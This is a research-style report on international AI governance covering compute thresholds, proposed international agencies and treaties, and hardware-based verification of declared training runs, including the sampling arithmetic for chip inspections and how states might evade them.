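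Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as plausible extremes. Public data make it hard to tell whether these forecasts are on course. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10²⁵ fits Kumar and Manning's starting point, but it puts only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above 10²⁶. Since then, the leading developers have published too little for a reliable count.

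The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A law that counted every variant would cover many more models.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 20,000 chips in the example above would take almost four years to perform that many. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is now about a hundredth of the computation used at the frontier.

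In October 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor, attacked a draft US bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The cost of training gives his prediction some support. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million hours on H100-class chips, or $14 million at an illustrative $2 an hour, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But the 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from only 12 developers. At that ratio, even Kumar and Manning's upper figure of 306 models would mean about 110 developers worldwide. The number would be higher if the law also covered companies that modify other people's models.

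A registry could instead set its threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a steady workload for a small office. But the office would need to know the size of the largest run, which a developer might have kept secret.

### Where compute and danger come apart

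McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months as developers find more efficient methods. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. A fixed threshold therefore fails in two ways. It covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier, and it misses models capable enough to have once been at the frontier.

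A relative threshold makes the second failure worse. The compute used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the threshold rises with it. Better methods also make each operation about two and a half times as effective each year, so the largest unregistered models gain the equivalent of at least ten times more compute annually. That may be acceptable to a regulator who worries mainly about the newest models, but not to one who worries about help with a biological weapon, because a model that can give that help is just as dangerous after the frontier has moved on.

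Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. A student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below a 10²⁵ threshold even if its teacher took 10²⁶. A registry could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but the rule would be hard to apply. So much text on the web now comes from AI that a developer may not know how many other models produced its training data.

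Training after the main run takes little compute but can greatly change a model's behaviour, as when OpenAI turned GPT-3, which only continued the text it was given, into the conversational ChatGPT. McKernon and colleagues would have developers count this later training in the compute they declare.

Their compute figure excludes the operations used to run the model, which have become more important. A model can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. According to November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so Larkfield's 50,000 chips could in theory produce ten million tokens a second from a trillion-parameter model. Even at a tenth of that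 speed, they could keep tens of thousands of agents working. A registry therefore needs to record the speed of the machines that run a model as well as the compute used to train it.

### Capability, spending or size of developer

A capability threshold would address the danger directly. Developers would have to register any model that scored above a set level on, for example, a test of hacking ability. McKernon and colleagues would eventually prefer this approach, but in 2024 they found the tests inadequate. A model also can't be tested until it has had at least some training, and its score depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out its abilities.

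For now, they propose that developers register any model that uses at least 10²⁶ FLOP or 10¹⁴ tokens in training, or has at least 10¹² active parameters. The token test would catch a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10¹⁴ tokens, even though its training would use only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute threshold would fall to 10²³ FLOP for models that lower the barrier to nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber attacks, or that can replicate themselves, and for models trained mainly on data about these subjects. A thousand chips can reach 10²³ FLOP in three days.

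This lower threshold could now cover many general-purpose models. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

One advantage of a spending threshold is that accountants already know how to audit costs. But it goes out of date even faster than a compute threshold, because each year methods improve and the same money also buys more operations. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. A state laboratory that runs on government-owned chips might also record very little spending. The developer's size is even easier to check, but neither revenue nor headcount is a good guide to computing power.

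Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter. Developers above the threshold have to fill in a form, and officials then use test results to decide which projects deserve attention. The threshold can be low, because including a harmless project by mistake only creates some paperwork. This is a good answer to Sacks, provided that the heavier duties depend on the test results. It doesn't help with distilled or unusually efficient models, because officials won't review the test results of a project that never enters the registry. A registry would need another rule to cover those models, such as a duty to register any model that shows a listed dangerous ability, however little compute it took.

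### Public or confidential entries

Hadfield and colleagues wanted entries kept confidential to protect trade secrets, and contrasted this with the public database in the EU's draft AI Act. McKernon and colleagues also favour confidential entries, but would add a public portal where anyone could check whether a developer had registered a given model. They fear that published test results would show criminals what a model can do and how to get round its safeguards. They also expect a private registry to be quicker to set up, partly because it would face less public scrutiny.

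McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that governments leak, and cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Keeping a registry confidential also prevents outsiders from pointing out missing entries, which readers did for the unofficial 2020 survey of AGI projects. For these reasons, the chip register would be public by default, perhaps with delays or redactions for shipments that thieves could intercept.

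A global registry also needs rules on which governments may see its entries. If each country keeps its own registry confidential, other countries have to take its word for what is in it. Letting every member see everything would allow them to check on each other, but a government that finds it is behind in AI may try to catch up. In nuclear regulation, the IAEA publishes the locations of power reactors, but McKernon and colleagues note that it shows most of its records on nuclear material only to authorised staff and member states.

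An AI registry could do the same by publishing the developer's name, the model's name and a rough size, and giving the addresses and exact figures only to inspectors. Test results would need more care. A full account of how testers got a model to design a pathogen would help an inspector judge the project, but anyone who stole it could follow the same steps. Inspectors might therefore have to read it at the developer's premises and leave without a copy.

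## What kinds of international body have been proposed?

Proposals for an international AI body differ most in whom the body would supervise. In some, it would inspect governments, which would each regulate their own companies. In others, the body itself would approve or forbid training runs.

The proposals also differ in which training runs they would cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 chip could reach the lowest in about a month, and the highest is the same as the EU's threshold. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and a few add another above which training would be banned.

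### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. A group of states would agree on minimum safety standards, and the organization would check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. It would also judge results, much as the Financial Action Task Force assesses countries on eleven outcomes in the fight against money laundering. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it excludes anything a state builds under its own authority for its military or intelligence services.

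The model comes from shipping and aviation. The International Maritime Organization has no enforcement powers, but ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short of its standards. Members can also act alone. In 2015, after an airliner from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh crashed, Britain stopped all flights to and from the resort without having to wait for an international vote.

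For AI, members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialised chips. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these trade bans into its own law to get a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. The stronger version makes the punishment automatic, so the effort falls on anyone who wants to prevent it. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch. If a member with a large market left, others might follow until the agreement weakened or collapsed.

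Each country's regulator would do the detailed work. Trager and colleagues sketch three licences: one for any model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, one for the company that trains it, and one for any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The international organization would normally see none of the companies' secrets, because inspectors who studied the leading laboratories might pass their methods to rival states. Smaller countries could ask the organization to inspect companies for them, but would still impose any penalties themselves.

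Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to those of a lift company. He said people would trust a lift less if only the building's owner had inspected it. The comparison supports the inspection service for small countries, but it is also an argument against leaving the United States and China to inspect their own laboratories.

### An agency that decides who may import chips

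*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also leaves the regulation of companies to governments. It proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national rules and, like the IAEA, promote research and share the technology's benefits. The only penalty would come under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar a country from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified its rules.

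National rules would tighten in stages. At first, a company would only notify its government of a planned frontier training run. Later it would submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval. Regulators would halt runs that broke the rules, and a company that refused oversight could not build up a large stock of chips. The agency's own powers would also grow slowly, starting with testing models and extending to trial inspections of data centres only in its last phase.

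Belfield relies on chips because so few companies make them. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that restricts nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many sites.

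He also suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies could run frontier training together in one large project, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase. Governments that helped decide who could buy chips would then also run the world's biggest AI project, so a country that lost its certificate would have good reason to suspect their motives.

### A treaty that bans the largest runs

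*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a much stricter design, under which an International Superintelligence Agency would be set up. The draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The agency is intended to prevent this. The treaty's drafters say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are best guesses.

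Article IV of the draft obliges states to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP begins, the state must send the agency all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give agency staff supervised access to the data. Smaller runs need no report. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run can go ahead, but the agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time.

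During a training run, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause of that run or of a whole class of runs. Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, has a lower limit, and states have to ban it above 10²³ FLOP. Under the draft, any training of a model older than the treaty counts as post-training.

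The draft also includes a registry of chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility declared to the agency. The state would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and update the list every 90 days. The agency could monitor how owners used the chips. If a majority of its council agreed, it could also inspect a suspected secret site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. A country would have to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year.

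*Article III* gives the council 15 seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have one, and the other ten go to countries elected by region for two years. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but an exception to the training limits needs two thirds, or ten votes. Exceptions could cover safety tests, self-driving cars or medical technology, for example, and could allow training runs above 10²⁴. In an emergency, the agency's Director-General could change the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

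### From a complaint to the use of force

A state that suspects another of cheating would first write to it. The accused state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that didn't settle the matter, the council could examine it. If the council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

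*Article XII* defines these actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Outside emergencies, a state must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must have credible evidence that someone is breaking the treaty in order to develop superintelligence, and its response must be proportionate. It must also publish a statement that explains its targets and what would make it stop.

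It does not need the council's permission. The council reviews each action afterwards, but a review can't undo an air strike. The evidence may also be weaker than it sounds, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This presumption would cover a drug company that trained an oversized biology model without permission.

Members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action. The draft would also allow strikes on countries outside the treaty, which have made no such promise. It bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and few governments would accept that a training run is an armed attack.

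A state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. It could still be a target after leaving.

### A council of two

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, produced a later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and the limit of 16 chips, but its council would start with only two members, the United States and China.

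They argue that these two countries matter most to any AI agreement, and that a smaller council can change the rules faster. Other powerful states could join the council later. The two would lead a coalition that restricted research into better AI methods and that approved and monitored training runs between the thresholds. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips. The coalition would respond to a project working towards superintelligence with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt the work by other means.

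Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement. They therefore propose building up to it, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Pauses, audits and narrower treaties

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which falls between certification and a ban. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Training runs above the threshold would remain legal as long as they passed the audits.

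This design depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify that a system is safe. An institute could therefore pause a project after finding a danger, but would have trouble explaining when the project was safe enough to resume.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes binding rules for far fewer developers. The plan is based on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common rules only for banks whose failure would threaten the whole system and left the rest to national law. The AI rules would cover models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also showed abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. The UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold. In return for accepting the rules, poorer countries would get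 help with computing power and open models. The plan includes no penalties, so it would need something like trade restrictions to deal with a state that broke the rules.

The most recent of these proposals starts from the rivalry between the United States and China, the two largest AI powers. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

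| Design | Whom the body supervises | What it may see | Who can halt a run | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | States | National laws and how well they work; companies only at a state's request | National regulator | Loss of certificate and trade restrictions |
| Belfield | States | National rules; data centres in the last phase | National regulator | No imports of advanced chips |
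| Draft treaty | States, and training runs from 10²² FLOP | Code, data, models and chips | The agency | Loss of AI hardware, sanctions, force |
| Scher and colleagues | States, and training runs from 10²² FLOP | Chip use, training methods and researchers' work | The coalition's authorities | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Developers above a compute threshold | Audits of models, security and management | A network of AI safety institutes | A pause in development |

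### Two training runs under two designs

Suppose a start-up plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The run would need 1,000 H100s for about two weeks and cost roughly $700,000 at $2 per chip per hour. Larkfield, the hypothetical company with 50,000 chips, plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 58 days and cost about $140 million.

Under certification, the start-up might not have to tell anyone, because its run is below the example threshold of 10²⁴ and its data centre has no more than 1,000 chips. It might need a company licence, but Trager and colleagues do not specify the threshold for one.

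Larkfield would need all three licences. Before training, it would send its national regulator a description of the data, the training procedure and the hardware. Larkfield or an outside tester would assess the risks, and the regulator could check that the run took place on the declared machines. If the regulator refused a licence, Larkfield could not lawfully start.

If the regulator approved a reckless run, however, the International AI Organization could not stop it. The organization could withdraw the country's certificate, but assessing a whole regulatory system would probably take longer than 58 days, so Larkfield would have its model before the first trade restriction took effect. In an uncertified country, Larkfield would struggle to buy more chips or sell its products abroad, but it could still finish the run if it already had its 50,000 chips.

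Under the draft treaty, the start-up's government would have to report the run and hand over the training code. The agency's 30 days are about twice as long as the training. If the start-up is building a model from scratch, it could then go ahead, subject to monitoring. If it wants to use the same compute to improve an existing open model, the run would be illegal because it is five times over the post-training limit. Many start-ups improve existing models because it is cheaper than starting from scratch.

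Larkfield's run would be a hundred times the main limit. Its government would have to forbid the run, or halt it if it had already begun. An exception would need the votes of ten council members, and the Director-General would have to consider the activity safe. A general-purpose model would be unlikely to get one. If Larkfield's government protected the project anyway, the council could demand its chips, and any other member with credible evidence could eventually attack the data centre.

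The start-up could evade some of this by using fewer chips. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s may stay outside the declared facilities, but it could pass the reporting threshold of 10²² in about 18 days. The government would still have to report the run, though no inspector would be watching the machines. The same cluster would need about two and a half years to reach 5 × 10²³, so the gap matters mainly for small runs.

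### Control by large states

An agency that can stop AI projects would be powerful, and the most obvious danger is that a few governments take it over. Trager and colleagues think this problem is harder for AI than for nuclear power. The main nuclear powers shared an interest in preventing other states from getting the bomb, but the leading AI states are competing with each other. Some governments might use the agency to learn rivals' secrets.

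Trager and colleagues list several ways to give powerful states more influence, including weighted votes, permanent seats and decisions by consensus, but don't choose a formula. They point to the IAEA, whose board reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. An AI body could do the same while keeping seats for countries that have no frontier developers. The leading states might not join without extra influence, but other states would have little reason to trust the body if the leading states had too much.

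The draft treaty gives large states little protection. The ten elected members could outvote all five permanent members, even on an exception. A quorum is ten members, so six votes could be enough to confirm a new training threshold. Any single country can block a formal amendment, but a change to the thresholds doesn't count as one. The United States and China seem very unlikely to accept this, since both can veto far less intrusive measures at the Security Council.

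The two-member council proposed by Scher and colleagues avoids that difficulty by excluding all other countries. Each member would have its own means of checking on the other, which would help safeguard both. But a third country would have no vote on rules that could deprive it of its chips, unless the two members admitted it.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement's chip tracking and its monitoring of researchers. They reply that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. They suggest that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse. Their reply is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence soon. They also compare the agreement with an unregulated race, when a certification scheme would be a fairer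 comparison because it involves much less surveillance.

### Companies, incumbents and newcomers

Companies could also gain too much influence. Trager and colleagues call industry capture of standards bodies an ever-present concern, and two of the twelve who wrote the proposal worked for Microsoft. They would reserve places on the board for technical experts and civil society, and they suggest limiting staff terms. They also praise the Forest Stewardship Council, a timber certifier that divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, so businesses can't outvote the other two groups. But the organization would have to consult AI companies closely when writing standards, because they have much of the expertise.

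The draft treaty gives companies no seats. But Article III has no rules on conflicts of interest, so an official who approved a company's runs could later take a job there.

Licensing also tends to favour established companies. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a company's licence would depend partly on its record of compliance, which a new company doesn't have. Their example threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would also catch many small developers, because a run of that size now costs only about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Belfield expects the burden to be light because only the richest companies can afford frontier runs, but that holds only if the threshold rises as frontier runs grow.

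The draft treaty would protect incumbents more directly. It limits training, not use, so the owners of today's largest models could probably keep running and selling them, while no newcomer could train anything comparable. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. The incumbents could barely improve their own models either, but nothing in the draft would stop them from raising prices once they no longer faced new competitors.

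### Appeals and money

The designs are weakest on appeals. Under certification, a company that lost its licence could presumably appeal to its national courts, as it can with other regulators. Trager and colleagues describe no way for a country to appeal the loss of its certificate, though that loss could shut its whole AI industry out of foreign markets. This is a serious omission because countries could easily use certification against each other in trade disputes.

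Under the draft treaty, only states can appeal to the Director-General or the council against excessive delays in reviewing a run, so the start-up would depend on its government to take up the case. The draft has no specific appeal against a pause order or a refusal, and no independent court. The council hears disputes between states, including complaints about Protective Actions, but no rule stops a member from voting on its own case, so a state that had bombed a data centre could help decide whether the bombing was justified.

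The draft has strong rules for whistleblowers. States must protect people who report hidden chips or illegal training, offer them asylum, and treat as void any secrecy agreement that would silence them. But the draft's examples of what whistleblowers might report don't include misconduct inside the agency.

Large states could also gain control through funding. The agency would charge members according to a version of the UN's scale, under which the United States and China together currently owe about two fifths of the regular budget. Either could cripple the agency by withholding its share. The council would set a minimum and a maximum contribution, and a low maximum would make the agency less dependent on these two states. States could make voluntary payments only for safety research and for helping members build expertise, which at least makes it harder for a donor to buy influence over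 inspections.

### Who can order a halt, and who answers for it?

The US government's action against Anthropic's Fable model shows how disruptive halting a model can be. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 30 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of milder remedies and of a trusted process for judging a model's risks. Users in other countries lost the models without a say in the decision. An international body could give them a say, but could also make the same mistake on a larger scale.

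*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test for any such power. It asks who inside an organisation can stop a system, who answers for letting it continue, who checks from outside, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A satisfactory answer must include a named person, a date, a figure that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. If nobody has tested the stop, the organisation should admit this.

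The test is meant mainly for companies and regulators, but the treaty designs do poorly on it too. The draft treaty gives the agency as a whole the power to pause a training run, without specifying which official signs the order or who is responsible if nobody does. It also doesn't provide for a rehearsal, so the first real pause order might go to a hostile government before anyone has tried the procedure with a friendly one.

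Speed is another weakness, because a right to order a pause is of little use if its holders learn of the danger after training has finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to publish how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check. The start-up's run would take two weeks to build and at least several more to check. In the OpenAI incident that ended with the attack on Hugging Face, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Larkfield could complete its entire run in that time.

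Rosenbacke and colleagues want one laboratory to start, without waiting for a treaty, by publishing who can stop its systems, with contracts and laws to follow. They looked at fifty older safeguards, from football referees to automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted on its own. But they only looked at rules that caught on, so we can't tell from their examples how often such a first step failed. Publication would also do nothing about a laboratory that chose not to publish.

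## How could developers' declarations be checked?

An international AI registry would need a way to check that developers describe their projects accurately. The United Nations runs two registers, one of spacecraft and one of weapons transfers, without inspectors or fines. Their track records give some idea of how well an AI registry would work without checks.

### Two registers without inspectors

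Governments have reported space launches to the UN since 1962, and a convention in force since 1976 requires its members to do so. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), which keeps the register, says on its web page *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* that governments have registered about 85% of all satellites, probes and other spacecraft. In July 2024, it put the figure at 88%. On 23 February 2026, UNOOSA was still processing 24 submissions, including some from the United States, Russia and China. It expects tens of thousands of new satellites this decade and has warned that registration must keep pace.

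Registering 85% of spacecraft is good for a list without penalties, but spacecraft are hard to hide. Outsiders can work out which ones are missing from the list because anyone with the right radar or telescope can see them, whereas nobody can watch a training run this way.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a closer parallel, because governments have more reason to keep weapons deals quiet. The General Assembly set it up in 1991 and asks governments to report each year on their transfers of seven kinds of major weapon, such as tanks and warships. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 175 states have reported at least once, but far fewer do so in any given year. Slides on reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty, a separate agreement, appear to count 72 reports to the register for 2025, or 37% of the UN's 193 members. Some of the others may just be late, since the count for 2024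 rose from 68 in an earlier edition of the slides to 76 in the later one.

The largest exporters report fairly consistently, so the register covers more of the arms trade than 37% suggests. The register also allows a simple check, since a seller's report should match the buyer's. But the check works only if both report, and even two honest reports don't show what the buyer does with the weapons. The proposed chip register, in which buyer and seller would both confirm each sale, wouldn't show what the buyer does with the chips either. To learn what the chips compute, an inspector needs evidence from the chips or the equipment around them.

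Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

### Shavit's scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and detailed design for such a check. (Chinchilla is a language model.) The design aims to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. It leaves consumer devices alone and tries to protect developers' secrets.

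The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, periodically saves a snapshot of whatever part of a model is in the chip's memory. The chip can keep just a hash of the snapshot, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Even a tiny change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. An inspector can therefore use the hash to recognise a model later without having seen it.

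Meanwhile the developer keeps a record of the training. For Larkfield, the hypothetical company with 50,000 chips and a 100-day run, this would include the data, the code, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.

The inspector then picks chips at random, reads their hashes and asks Larkfield which declared run produced each one. Larkfield has to show where in its record the model gives the same hash. If it had secretly kept training after the declared end date, some of its chips would hold hashes that matched nothing in the record.

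Larkfield could also invent a record, so the inspector replays parts of the training run. The inspector takes one saved copy of the model, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. Replaying the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector picks stretches at random. Suppose Larkfield saved a copy every ten minutes, dividing its run into 14,400 stretches. If it had falsified a fifth of them, replaying 14 would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one. A cluster of 1,000 similar chips could do that in about five days. If Larkfield had falsified only 1% of the stretches, the inspector would need to replay about 300 for the same chance, which would take the cluster more than three months.

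The last part of the scheme is a directory of who owns which chips, from the factory onward. Without it, Larkfield could train on chips that the inspector didn't know about and so would never sample.

### Why 300 chips can be enough

If a share *f* of all chips took part in a forbidden run and the inspector picks *n* chips at random, the probability of picking at least one of the guilty chips is:

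P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of chips took part and an inspector picks 300 chips at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of missing the chips that took part, so the chance that all 300 miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of picks needed depends heavily on the share of chips that took part but hardly at all on the total, so 300 is enough whether a country has 100,000 chips or ten million.

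| Share of chips in the forbidden run | Chips to check for 95% probability | Chips to check for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

In a country with ten million chips, Larkfield's 50,000 would be 0.5% of the total, so an inspector would need to check about 600 chips.

These figures assume a random sample, which is hard to arrange because chips sit together in data centres. Suppose a country has 100 data centres of equal size, and the whole forbidden run took place in one of them. An inspector who reduced travel by visiting 30 sites and checking ten chips at each would still check 300 chips, but would have only a 30% chance of visiting the site of the run. A 95% chance would require visiting 95 sites. Reading the chips remotely would avoid the travel, but the inspector would then have to trust the connection. If the owner chooses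 which chips to present, the chance of detecting the run can fall to zero.

The figures also assume that the chips' snapshots are reliable. Suppose again that 1% of the country's chips took part, but that the owner erased the snapshots on 90% of them without leaving a trace. Only 0.1% of the country's chips would still hold evidence, and checking 300 would have a 26% chance of finding one. If the owner could erase the snapshots on every chip that took part, inspectors would find no evidence however many chips they checked.

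Tampering that leaves a mark is much less of a problem, because a damaged chip is a reason to investigate. If the owner tampered with every incriminating chip but the inspector could recognise the tampering on half of them, 300 checks would still succeed 78% of the time. Because no hardware can prevent tampering completely, Ansari recommends hardware that reveals it, like the equipment used in IAEA inspections.

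Inspections can deter cheating even if they might miss it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that a government that wants to keep a violation secret has to escape detection every time. It has reason to obey if the probability of being caught, multiplied by what it would lose, exceeds what it hopes to gain. Even a 26% chance of being caught could be enough if the loss were more than about four times the gain.

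### When a replay does not match

The same calculation can give slightly different results on different computers, because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that divides training into blocks and allows for these differences. The checker first compares hashes, which must match exactly, to make sure that nobody has altered the records, then recomputes a block and accepts any result within a set tolerance. Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but makes cheating easier. Cankaya describes another approach, a system called Verde that fixes the order of the arithmetic so that several types of Nvidia chip give identical results.

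A clever forgery might also pass a partial replay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved problem and calls for tests to detect code and data designed to fool a replay.

When a replay fails, the inspector may not know whether the developer cheated or the cause was innocent, such as a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of workloads a day. Even if only one check in 100,000 gave a false alarm, every million checks would produce ten. An agreement would soon collapse if governments treated each of these as a violation, but cheating would carry little risk if developers could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for common faults first, and to agree in advance how an investigation would proceed and end.

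### Six layers of verification

Shavit's scheme depends heavily on one kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts, and concluded that governments could combine six largely independent sources:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. taps on the network cables between chips
3. sensors, such as power meters
4. whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence agencies

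Each layer could in principle reveal a violation by itself, so a cheat would have to evade all six. Baker and colleagues think cheats will probably be able to evade the first three until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

The first three layers all rely on hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, gives two reasons for checking hardware: training a frontier model requires a great deal of it, and that much hardware is easy to detect.

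Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which isolates data while the chip works on it. The chip can also sign a statement of which code it ran. An inspector who relies on this signature has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a Chinese inspector may not want to trust an American one. Examining the chip doesn't remove the need for trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

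A meter inside each chip could count its operations. Ansari describes a design in which each chip would contain 10,000 small security blocks that use up an allowance as the chip works, together taking up less than 1% of an H100. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. On that estimate, if work started in January 2027, meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but they are meant for debugging software, and an owner can access them through the firmware.

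New features also don't help with chips that companies have already bought. Baker and colleagues warn that governments may have to replace insecure chips, which would be very expensive. The main argument for external devices is that technicians can fit some of them to existing machines. Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and install external devices in as little as several months of focused work.

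A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable, so an inspector can compare it with what the developer declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al., 2026) proposes a tap where a data centre connects to the outside world. Taps can also be placed deeper inside the building, but each one misses some traffic. For example, a tap on the cables between racks misses the traffic within each rack, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

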